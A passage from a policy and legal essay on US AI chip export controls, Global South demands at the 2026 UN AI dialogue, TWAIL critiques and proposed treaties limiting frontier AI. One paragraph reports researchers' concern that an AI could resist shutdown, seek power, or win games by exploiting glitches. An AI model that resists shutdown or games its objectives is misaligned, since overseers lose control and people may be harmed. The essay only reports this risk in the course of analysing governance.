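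A tribunal created under the Marshall Islands' agreement with the United States awarded more than $2 billion for damage to health and land, but the fund set aside to pay claims was only $150 million. The ban treaty makes any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries it affected. No state that has tested nuclear weapons has joined, so for now governments that did not cause the damage would have to pay for a trust fund.

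## United States limits on exports of AI chips

The nuclear ban treaty applies the same rules to every member, but it does not bind the states that have nuclear weapons. The United States sets its export controls on AI chips without needing any other government's agreement. These controls still affect almost every country because the chips used to train the most capable AI systems mostly depend on American technology.

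The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was the most ambitious version of these limits and ranked every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply, so its main limits never took effect. Still, no government has written a more detailed plan for dividing countries by their access to AI.

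### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The largest exception was for companies based in the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could generally buy the chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on to others.

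The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS already presumed it would refuse applications to export the most advanced chips to them, and the Framework kept this policy. The embargo list also included Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had no prospect of training a frontier model. They were in the same group as China because BIS had reused a list drawn up to control sales of weapons.

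Every other country, about 120 in total according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, was in the middle group. The group included India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, but also Switzerland, Israel and Poland, so it was not limited to the Global South. However, all 18 favored places were rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

### What Portugal could have imported

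Portugal, a NATO member, was in the middle group. BIS measured its allowance in "total processing performance", a score based on how many calculations a chip can do per second and how precise they are. Portugal's basic allowance through 2027 was 790 million points. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts this at about 50,000 advanced chips, which works out to about 15,800 points each. The other limits, converted at the same rate, are as follows.

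| Route | Limit in points | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for the whole country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if Portugal's government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| A Portuguese company that passed an American security review | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

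A Portuguese university could have bought 1,000 chips a year without using any of the national allowance. A cloud company that wanted 10,000 would have needed a license, and its purchase would have used a fifth of the allowance. Once the allowance ran out, BIS would have refused further applications.

Portugal's government had to give the assurances, which, according to the White House, would have aligned the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The company route required what BIS called an intensive application. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sold to an approved company did not count against the national allowance.

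A company from a country in the top group could also win approval to build data centers around the world. It could then put up to 7 percent of its total AI computing power in Portugal, and up to 25 percent in all countries outside the top group combined. Portugal might therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips, but companies approved by BIS would have owned most of the extra ones.

BIS set the allowances for middle-group companies so that they would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing power needed for the most advanced models. Unlike the NPT, which fixed its two classes of state with a 1967 cutoff date, the Framework would have let the middle group advance while trying to keep it the same distance behind the frontier.

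### Control of trained models

The Framework also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a license to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and applied a presumption of denial to recipients outside the top group. Companies from the top group could store their weights in middle-group countries under strict security conditions.

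BIS exempted published weights and any unpublished model no more capable than the best published one, so the effective threshold would rise as open models improved. It regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for capability but said it would consider better measures.

These rules also applied to some models made abroad. If a Brazilian company had trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American controls, it would have needed an American license to send its own model to Argentina, and BIS would probably have refused.

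People in middle-group countries could still have used American models over the internet, because the Framework put no new restrictions on that. Article V of the NPT similarly promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions but not the devices. That promise was at least part of a treaty, whereas an American company or a later administration could have cut off access to a model at any time.

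### Security and leadership

BIS gave serious security reasons for the rule. It warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also had evidence that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. Finally, it argued that spreading the technology in stages would give developers time to understand each generation's risks before the largest chip clusters and most advanced model weights spread around the world. This last reason is the best defense of the one-year delay because it does not depend on accusing countries such as Portugal or Brazil of wrongdoing.

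The rule was also openly meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The American export law of 2018 treats technological leadership as part of national security. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and frontier training to stay in the United States. American companies that sought approval to build data centers worldwide had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States, even if the alternative was an ally such as Japan. This requirement fits the economic aim better than the aim of preventing theft, though BIS could reply that any export, even to an ally, increases the risk of theft.

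### How governments reacted

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested. These complaints were about which group EU members were in. Like India's campaign for nuclear trade, they sought a better position for the governments making them, and would not have helped Nigeria if they had succeeded.

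BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) accepted part of the complaint, saying that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It also said the rule would have stifled American innovation. American chip companies had lobbied against the limits too, so it is hard to tell how much the foreign protests influenced the rescission.

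The administration planned to negotiate with individual countries instead, according to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*. This suited governments with something to offer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates, both of which had been middle-group countries. A poor country of little strategic importance might have done better under the Framework, which at least gave every middle-group country the same basic allowance.

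In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, in an attempt to show that the country could be trusted. The government was using its own law to help enforce American policy, presumably to protect its growing data center industry. The permit rule did not keep Malaysia off the American list of restricted destinations the following year.

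### From withdrawal to the remote-access rule

BIS stopped enforcing the Framework in May 2025 but did not remove it from the regulations for another eighteen months. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations from July 2025, still lists the 18 favored places, but the space for governments that had given security assurances is blank.

Policy toward China loosened in one respect on 15 January 2026, when BIS began considering applications to sell certain chips there case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* names Nvidia's H200 as one of these chips. Under one of the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. When President Trump announced the change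 in December 2025, he said the United States would get 25 percent of the proceeds. This arrangement made the controls look partly like a source of revenue and is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese access to advanced chips is too dangerous to permit.

At the same time, BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips abroad. In May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needed a license wherever it was located. Quartz (2026) links the guidance to questions about whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. This gap appeared after BIS stopped enforcing the Framework, which supports the Biden administration's argument that chips would still get through if controls applied only to China.

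Renting chips was another way around the controls, since a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to prevent such remote access from defeating the limits on shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million points of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. That threshold is only about 760 chips at the Framework's conversion rate.

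The rule applies worldwide and adds together the capacity of linked data centers. It also covers later changes, such as when an owner starts renting to Chinese customers long after buying the chips. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The same rule formally removed most of the Framework, including the control on model weights. But it required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thought the chips might be diverted from those countries. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt, although exporters must report the sales. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

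Nineteenth-century unequal treaties also gave foreigners a better legal position than local people. The comparison has limits, since Malaysia can still tax, regulate or exclude the American company. But the exemption ranks companies by nationality inside a country that has not itself been accused of misusing the chips.

### Who decided, and who can change rank

BIS used two tests for the top group: whether a government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and whether its country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. Outsiders can check the conduct covered by the first test, but the second is largely a test of political alignment with the United States, so the United States itself passes automatically. The Framework's preamble does not explain how BIS applied the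 tests to individual countries, so Portugal could not tell why Ireland qualified and it did not.

The White House said it had consulted foreign allies and partners on the Framework over ten months. Anyone could comment on the Framework, but it took effect on release, four months before the comment period closed. The 2026 rule also took effect before the public could comment on it. Other governments had less say over these rules than the non-aligned states had over the NPT, because the NPT's drafters needed those states to sign it.

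Countries can change rank more easily than under the NPT, but only at American discretion, and a country that rises gets no right to keep its new rank. Earlier controls on computers worked the same way. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) moved all second-tier countries into the first tier. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) moved Bulgaria from the third tier to the first. The 2025 withdrawal improved the position of about 120 countries at once, and the 2026 rule then lowered five of them.

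BIS was trying to prevent diversion, not to punish the middle group, and Chinese buyers' use of Malaysia shows that the concern was reasonable. The five countries added in 2026 nevertheless bear some of the burden of a dispute between the United States and China. A published standard for leaving the list would let them reduce that burden by improving their own controls.

### Legalized hegemony or trade control?

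Simpson's book predates these controls by two decades, and the Framework meets almost no part of his definition of legalized hegemony. One state made the rule under its own statute, and the other 18 members of the top group had no share in that power. France can veto an amendment to the NPT, but it could not have stopped BIS from moving France to the middle group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began without its customers' agreement, but it needed consensus among several exporting states.

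The controls do have a legal form. They consist of hundreds of detailed provisions that companies can be penalized for breaking. The law is domestic, but it has effects abroad because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips produced with American technology or tools. This claim, known as the foreign direct product rule, can cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Indonesia. The 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope for advanced chips.

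The legal method is better described as ordinary trade control, since exporting states have long sorted destinations into groups, required licenses and attached conditions to the use of what they sell. But the Framework had a more ambitious aim than most trade controls. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, a commentary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes multi-year quotas that "meter access to computing power in most countries". Limiting how much of a general-purpose technology a whole country may acquire is an attempt to manage that country's place in the world economy.

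The US export controls are probably best described as unilateral hegemony through domestic law. They lack the recognition that would make them legalized hegemony in Simpson's sense, but the Framework created a way to gain some. Every government that gave security assurances in return for a doubled allowance would have formally accepted American terms. If enough had done so, a national export rule could gradually have become an international order in which states consented to a lower rank. No government had appeared on the list of those granted the doubled allowance by July 2025. Malaysia's permit rule is weaker evidence of recognition, because a country can adapt to a powerful supplier without accepting its right to set the terms.

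The United States did not need a treaty to limit chip exports, so it could act quickly. But no other government had promised to uphold the Framework, and a new president could abandon it by issuing a press release.

### Does a supplier owe anyone AI chips?

Defenders of the controls can reply that a supplier has no duty to sell its most dangerous goods. States refuse to sell missiles and nerve agents without having to prove that each buyer they turn away has done something wrong. Sovereign equality gives Brazil the right to develop its own chips, but not a right to buy American ones. The NPT's non-nuclear members can invoke Article IV, which they got in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Middle-group countries made no comparable bargain over AI, so the United States broke no promise to them by restricting exports.

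This reply rebuts the strongest version of the complaint, that the United States has a general duty to sell, though trade law qualifies the reply somewhat. World Trade Organization rules normally forbid export quotas, but they allow a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. China began a case against earlier American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not for the organization to judge. Panels in other disputes have rejected that view. However, the organization has had no working appeals body since 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so the United States could appeal an adverse ruling and stop it from becoming binding. The more powerful state may have some duty under trade law, but no court can effectively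 enforce it.

The reply also covers only the supplier's own goods. It justifies refusing to sell a chip much better than it justifies telling a Brazilian company where it may send a model the company trained itself. BIS has now dropped that control. But on the day it withdrew the Framework, it warned industry about the risks of using Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, which it believed had probably been made in breach of American export rules. The United States was therefore discouraging customers from buying elsewhere while limiting its own sales, which goes beyond declining to sell.

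Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe computing power and chips as "gatekeepers" to AI. They cite a count of about 4,438 data centers in the United States and 260 in all of Africa. A refusal to sell matters more when one government controls most of the supply, because it can decide whether a country develops the technology at all. That control doesn't create a legal duty to sell, but it does give the supplier a stronger moral reason to explain its rankings and to restrict only what the danger requires. Cai and Guan's figures also suggest that export controls are only part of the problem, since Africa would still lack data centers, electricity and capital if the United States abolished every restriction.

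### China on both sides of the line

China is hard to place in any account that divides the world into privileged and subordinate states. It is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, and is second only to the United States in frontier AI. Yet American chip controls put it in the lowest group, and they also apply to Chinese companies in other countries.

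China's nuclear rank rests on a test before a fixed date, while its rank for chips depends on an arms embargo that the United States imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also cites concerns about military modernization and surveillance. These reasons mainly concern conduct, but the controls apply to any company with a Chinese parent, whatever that company does, so a maker of translation software can face the same license requirement as a military contractor. BIS can reasonably answer that it cannot reliably tell who ends up using the chips.

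American officials treat China more as a rival whose progress they want to slow, and sometimes as a customer, than as an outlaw state in Simpson's sense. They were arranging to sell it H200 chips in the same year that they restricted its remote access to other chips. China's veto also gives it protection that Iraq never had. The Security Council could not make the American controls a duty for all states, as it did with controls on weapons materials in Resolution 1540, unless China agreed. But the veto gives China no power over BIS, which may be one reason the United States prefers to act through export law.

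In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The problem is real, and China's openly published models have given poorer countries an alternative to American ones. But China would also gain influence by hosting the organization. Whether weaker states gained as much would depend on the organization's voting system and whether its rules also bound China.

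China has also used supply controls. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, would need a Chinese export license. The measure closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it within weeks under a truce with the United States, but had shown that it objected more to being the target of such controls than to the method.

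Cai and Guan group China's approach to AI governance with those of the United States and the European Union, as outside frameworks that put pressure on Southern countries to choose, rather than treating China as another member of the Global South. This is persuasive because a country that depends on imported chips faces a similar problem whether the supplier is in California or Shenzhen. China can fairly object to American controls on its own behalf, but being denied American chips does not give it the same interests as Malaysia or Brazil.

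## What Southern lawyers and groups ask of AI governance

The United States ranks countries in its chip controls, and most of those countries had little say in writing the rules. Their governments could say what rules they wanted instead at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In their main statements, Southern governments asked for money, computing power and a larger part in decisions, but proposed no limit on who may build frontier AI.

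### A seat for everyone

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Geneva meeting, and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

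The Dialogue was meant for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice, after which the co-chairs would write a summary. It could not adopt rules. Far more countries took part in the Dialogue in Geneva than in the committee that debated the NPT, but unlike that committee, they had no treaty text to change.

In his opening speech, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. He also said a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which he had earlier put at $3 billion. By his figures, private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, so the fund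 would equal less than 1 percent of that.

### What governments wanted

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often takes joint positions with China at the UN. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue." The group asked for permanent programs to build up universities, regulators and research centers, and for voluntary funding to pay for them. It also wanted UN bodies to coordinate their work and the Dialogue to produce practical partnerships. According to the statement, the next divide will be over the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it.

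The statement warned against leaving governance to countries that already have the greatest technological capabilities. China is one of them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) places most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability in the United States and China.

The G77 did not mention chip export controls, although they affect many of its members. One possible reason is that the group needs positions all members can accept, and their situations differ. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, had already arranged chip purchases with Washington.

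The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asking governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource" and to make technology transfer mandatory. It also wanted developing countries to help write safety standards and methods for evaluating models.

India had earlier hosted a forum for these demands, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the global AI series to be held in the Global South. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, in a South Centre policy brief, consider it proof that developing countries' priorities can lead the agenda. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, whose first theme is "democratising AI resources". At the summit, frontier companies committed to studying how people use AI and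 to testing models in more languages. These two commitments could help Southern users, but they do not restrict what the companies build.

Many non-aligned governments also put access to technology first in nuclear negotiations, but they could promise to renounce nuclear weapons in return. The G77 did not offer to give anything up in Geneva, and no incumbent had asked it to.

### The joint civil society statement

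Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement before the meeting. They said that AI development has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order lacks legitimacy. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organization that belongs to the Alliance, published the full text.

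The groups criticize American and Chinese companies together, saying that a handful of them control over 90 percent of the world's AI data center capacity. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, distinguishes more between the two governments, contrasting American deregulation with China's stated vision of global collaboration. The groups may have found it easier than the G77 to criticize China because they did not have to agree on a text with its government.

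They made five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", with a precautionary approach to new systems and minimum standards for work and the environment
- common but differentiated responsibilities in international cooperation on AI
- a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, and a binding treaty on transnational corporations
- data rules that respect each country's development and let communities control the reuse of their data
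- a public computing facility, or "CERN for AI", modeled on the European physics laboratory, where governments share equipment that few could afford alone

The second demand comes from climate law, in which every state has duties but richer states have heavier ones. Applying this principle to AI would create another two-tier regime, this time favoring weaker states, so these groups are not asking for identical rules. They use the principle to argue for commitments to fund AI infrastructure and models in the South. The principle could also support making incumbents accept limits on frontier AI first, but that conclusion is not in the statement.

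The moratorium would cover systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, whoever made them. Southern governments that buy surveillance technology would lose it too, which may help explain why the G77 did not ask for the same thing. The public computing facility would need many advanced chips, and under current rules the United States could refuse to license them.

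After the meeting, both networks joined three other coalitions in asking the co-chairs to list systems that governments should ban or suspend. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) includes in that list AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Such a ban would probably affect frontier developers first, because their models are the most capable. It would still limit what a system can do, and no separate class of countries would be allowed to build it.

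### What came of it

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, the gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The first includes the point that countries need capacity as well as access, much as the G77 had argued. None of the four includes a ban or a moratorium.

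The UN also launched an expanded online guide to its AI programs. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records officials saying that the guide covers 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one UN body. The guide may help a ministry find a course or fellowship, but it does not provide the computing power that Southern governments requested.

Some participants doubted that the meeting had given poorer countries enough attention. Sidgel, who attended from a digital rights group in Nepal, found in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026) that these countries' circumstances got comparatively little discussion. Sidgel could attend because an outside project paid, and in April the G77 had asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives. Sidgel wants Southern governments to agree on common positions before the next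 Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Narayanan and Danish want later meetings held in the South, partly because visas for Geneva and New York are hard to get.

### TWAIL writing on AI

The co-chairs' summary describes the gaps between countries but not what caused them. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, argue that international law is one of the causes. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh teaches law in Toronto, and Miracle Okumu Mudeyi is training as an advocate in Kenya. They see the dominance of a few powers over AI research, data and rules as a continuation of imperialism by technological means.

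Effoduh and Mudeyi compare the collection of Africans' data to the colonial export of raw materials. Foreign companies collect the data, often without consent or payment, and use it to improve products that they sell back to Africans. Effoduh and Mudeyi blame investment treaties, which protect foreign companies against new regulation, and World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property, which favor companies that already own technology. Their main example is Free Basics, a Facebook program that offered limited free internet access and, they say, collected large amounts of user data in return.

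The comparison with raw materials has limits, because a country still has its data after a company copies it, though it loses a share of the profits and some control over how others use the data. Effoduh and Mudeyi also cite no case in which an investor used a treaty to defeat a data law, and governments have had some room to act. India's telecommunications regulator, for example, effectively banned Free Basics in 2016.

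Their second subject is labor. AI companies need people to label training data and review disturbing material, and contractors hire many of them in the Global South. Effoduh and Mudeyi write that moderators in Kenya earn very little, suffer severe psychological trauma and get inadequate mental health support, and they call for laws that guarantee fair wages, job security and psychological care. This is perhaps the most practical part of the essay, because a government can regulate employers on its own territory without waiting for a treaty, though a contractor might then move the work elsewhere.

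Effoduh and Mudeyi also object that African governments have to adapt to rules written without them, such as the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, make a similar complaint but describe more rulemaking in the South. They count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The African Union's 2024 strategy has its own categories of risk, including environmental damage and threats to African values. But the strategy is not binding, and an African company that sells AI in Europe still has to follow the European law.

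Effoduh and Mudeyi propose three main remedies: international law should recognize data sovereignty, African and other Southern countries should develop AI together, and lawyers should stop treating technology as neutral. They also support a UN treaty on AI, provided it redistributes authority and gives the South equitable representation in standard-setting bodies.

Data sovereignty has the same weakness as many TWAIL appeals to the state. A law that keeps data inside a country may protect citizens from a foreign company but make it easier for their own government to watch them. Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers. The joint civil society statement handles this problem better because it would also give communities rights over data.

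### A human right to the benefits of AI

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Transnational Human Rights Review) that closing the AI divide is a legal duty and not charity. They rely on the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 2(1) requires each party to take steps toward the covenant's rights, both by itself and through international assistance and cooperation. Article 15 recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

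They turn this duty into four tests of an AI policy: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in standards, and whether the policy builds capacity. They propose tools such as mixed public and private finance, staged access to computing power, data centers near renewable energy, and models with published weights.

More than 170 states have accepted the covenant, which makes it a better basis for a claim than a general appeal to fairness. But the United States, which has the most frontier developers, signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, so it is not bound by the duty. China is a party. Wealthy parties have also resisted reading Article 2(1) as obliging them to give specific help to a specific country. Even where Article 15 applies, a government could argue that selling cheap access to a finished model is enough to share the benefits of science. The test of whether a policy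 builds capacity is meant to set a higher standard, but the covenant's wording supports that test less directly.

Effoduh and Mudeyi criticize the concentration of AI development, but they do not discuss chip export controls, the danger that people might lose control of a very capable system, or whether a treaty should restrict who may build frontier AI. Effoduh and colleagues propose tools that would widen access, not restrict development. Neither text therefore takes a position for or against limits on frontier AI.

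Readers have to infer a TWAIL position on such limits. TWAIL scholars' distrust of rules written elsewhere is a reason to oppose a treaty that incumbents draft for everyone else, but their opposition to concentrated power is a reason to support one that restrains the incumbents themselves.

### Southern reasons to fear highly capable AI

Effoduh and Mudeyi say that debates on AI ethics reflect the "moral anxieties of the Global North". Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that the South has its own reasons to fear extremely powerful AI, though a reader might count that fear among those anxieties. Three of the five authors have worked with the ILINA Program, a research group in Kenya, and another directs an AI risk program at the paper's Canadian publisher.

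They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, with little supervision. In December 2024, they expected such systems within five to ten years. Nineteen months later, Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI systems were already writing code and acting online with less and less human oversight.

The first reason is economic. Many Southern countries have developed by offering cheap labor, first in factories and later in telemarketing and computer services. If AI can do this work, foreign companies may bring it home and automate it, and better robots could lead them to do the same with manufacturing. Richer countries would lose jobs too, but Abungu and colleagues expect those countries and China to receive most of the gains.

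The second reason is war. AI could make attacks cheaper and let small groups carry out large ones, possibly including attacks with new biological weapons. Abungu and colleagues argue that even armed groups in poor countries could obtain such systems, because foreign powers already arm the sides in civil wars, as several are accused of doing in Sudan, and because smuggling and falling prices would spread the technology further.

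Third, a repressive government could use AI agents to track its critics continuously. It could also use automated weapons against protesters, without the risk that soldiers would refuse to fire. Abungu and colleagues think many Southern countries have weak protection against this because their courts are open to influence and their data laws are poorly enforced or missing. They cite reports that Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and politicians. This is among their strongest arguments, because the tools would extend what governments are doing now.

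The fourth reason, manipulation, has weaker support. In surveys, people in Brazil, India and South Africa express more trust in AI than people in rich countries do, and Abungu and colleagues add that lower levels of education may leave people less able to detect manipulation. But much of their evidence on education comes from studies of false information, and people who say they trust AI are not necessarily easy to manipulate. The argument might also remind a TWAIL reader of older claims that colonized peoples needed protection from their own ignorance. Abungu and colleagues conclude instead that Southern countries should have more influence over the companies building AI.

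Fifth, AI could make Western culture more dominant. Models learn mostly from online text that overrepresents some societies, and developers then use human ratings to adjust the models' answers. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that attributed a shift toward more secular values between two OpenAI models to the use of these ratings. They doubt that further training on local data would change a model's basic assumptions. If they are right, a country that wants AI reflecting its own culture may have to train a model from scratch, so any limit on who can do that would do more harm to the South.

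The sixth reason is that developers might fail to give AI safe goals. A system that resisted shutdown and sought power could cause mass death or human extinction. Abungu and colleagues offer mostly theoretical evidence for this, along with small examples such as programs that win games by exploiting glitches. The danger would be global, so this reason is less specific to the South than the other five. But Abungu and colleagues argue that it would be particularly unjust for people in the South to die because of a technology that others built and mainly benefited from.

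They think national regulation would do little, since people can reach foreign models through the internet and the data centers may be abroad. They also write that they knew of no Southern regulator that had investigated the use of AI in its society. That seems too pessimistic, because in July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It lifted the order the next month, after Meta agreed to changes.

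Abungu and colleagues mainly advise governments to act while companies are still developing these systems. They recommend appointing expert groups on highly capable AI, writing policies for it, and forming coalitions to press leading companies and Western governments. They do not say what such a coalition could threaten to withhold. The nuclear powers needed weaker states' votes to extend the NPT in 1995, whereas companies can train models without any state's vote.

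A government could accept this advice and still ask for everything on the G77's list. The conflict is over openness. The South Centre wants to promote open-source AI so that countries do not depend on one foreign supplier, and Effoduh and colleagues recommend models with published weights. But Abungu and colleagues' fears about armed groups are a reason not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

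## Proposed treaties to confine or halt frontier AI

In Geneva, Southern governments proposed no limit on who may build frontier AI. Researchers, most of them at American institutions, have been drafting such limits since 2023. They mainly fear that a developer will lose control of a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task, and that this will harm everyone. None of their proposals has become law.

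Four texts cover the main options. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on great powers to deter one another by threatening sabotage, while keeping AI chips from "rogue actors". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is a draft treaty that sets the same ceiling on training compute for every country.

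| Design | Who may build the most advanced AI | Who decides | What other countries receive | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | No voting rule; the United States and China might lead | Scientific results, later a share of economic gains | No AI chips or equipment to make them |
| Chips for Peace | Developers in member states that meet common safety standards | Members negotiate, with the United States and its allies at the core | Cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | No advanced AI hardware or software |
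| Superintelligence Strategy | Rival powers, short of a bid for dominance | Each power judges its rivals | Licensed chip purchases | Sabotage for great powers, denial of chips for "rogue actors" |
| MIRI draft | Nobody above 10^24 operations | The United States and China, each with a veto | Supervised use of AI chips and existing models | Sanctions, no chips and, as a last resort, force |

### How the designs would work

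Only MAGIC could train models using more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. Member governments would require cloud companies to block larger runs elsewhere. Any country could join and receive the laboratory's results, beginning with narrow scientific work such as new medicines. But few researchers would have access to the laboratory, and it would vet its findings before sharing them even with members, since a method for improving small models might also make large ones more dangerous. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a country could belong for years without learning to build anything. The proposal also lacks a voting rule, so it is impossible to tell how much influence a member such as Kenya would have.

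Hausenloy and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent because it let developing countries produce lifesaving medicines. A TWAIL reader would object to this history because the agreement required most members to grant patents on medicines, and developing countries had to campaign for the freedom to use its exceptions.

O'Keefe took the name Chips for Peace from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under the plan, states that expected to gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programs to spread the benefits, especially in the Global South. Recipients should be "in the driver's seat" in describing the benefits they want. Because the United States and its allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, they could exclude states that broke the rules. O'Keefe acknowledges the American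 interest in this plan, which would compete with China's development programs. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but concedes that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

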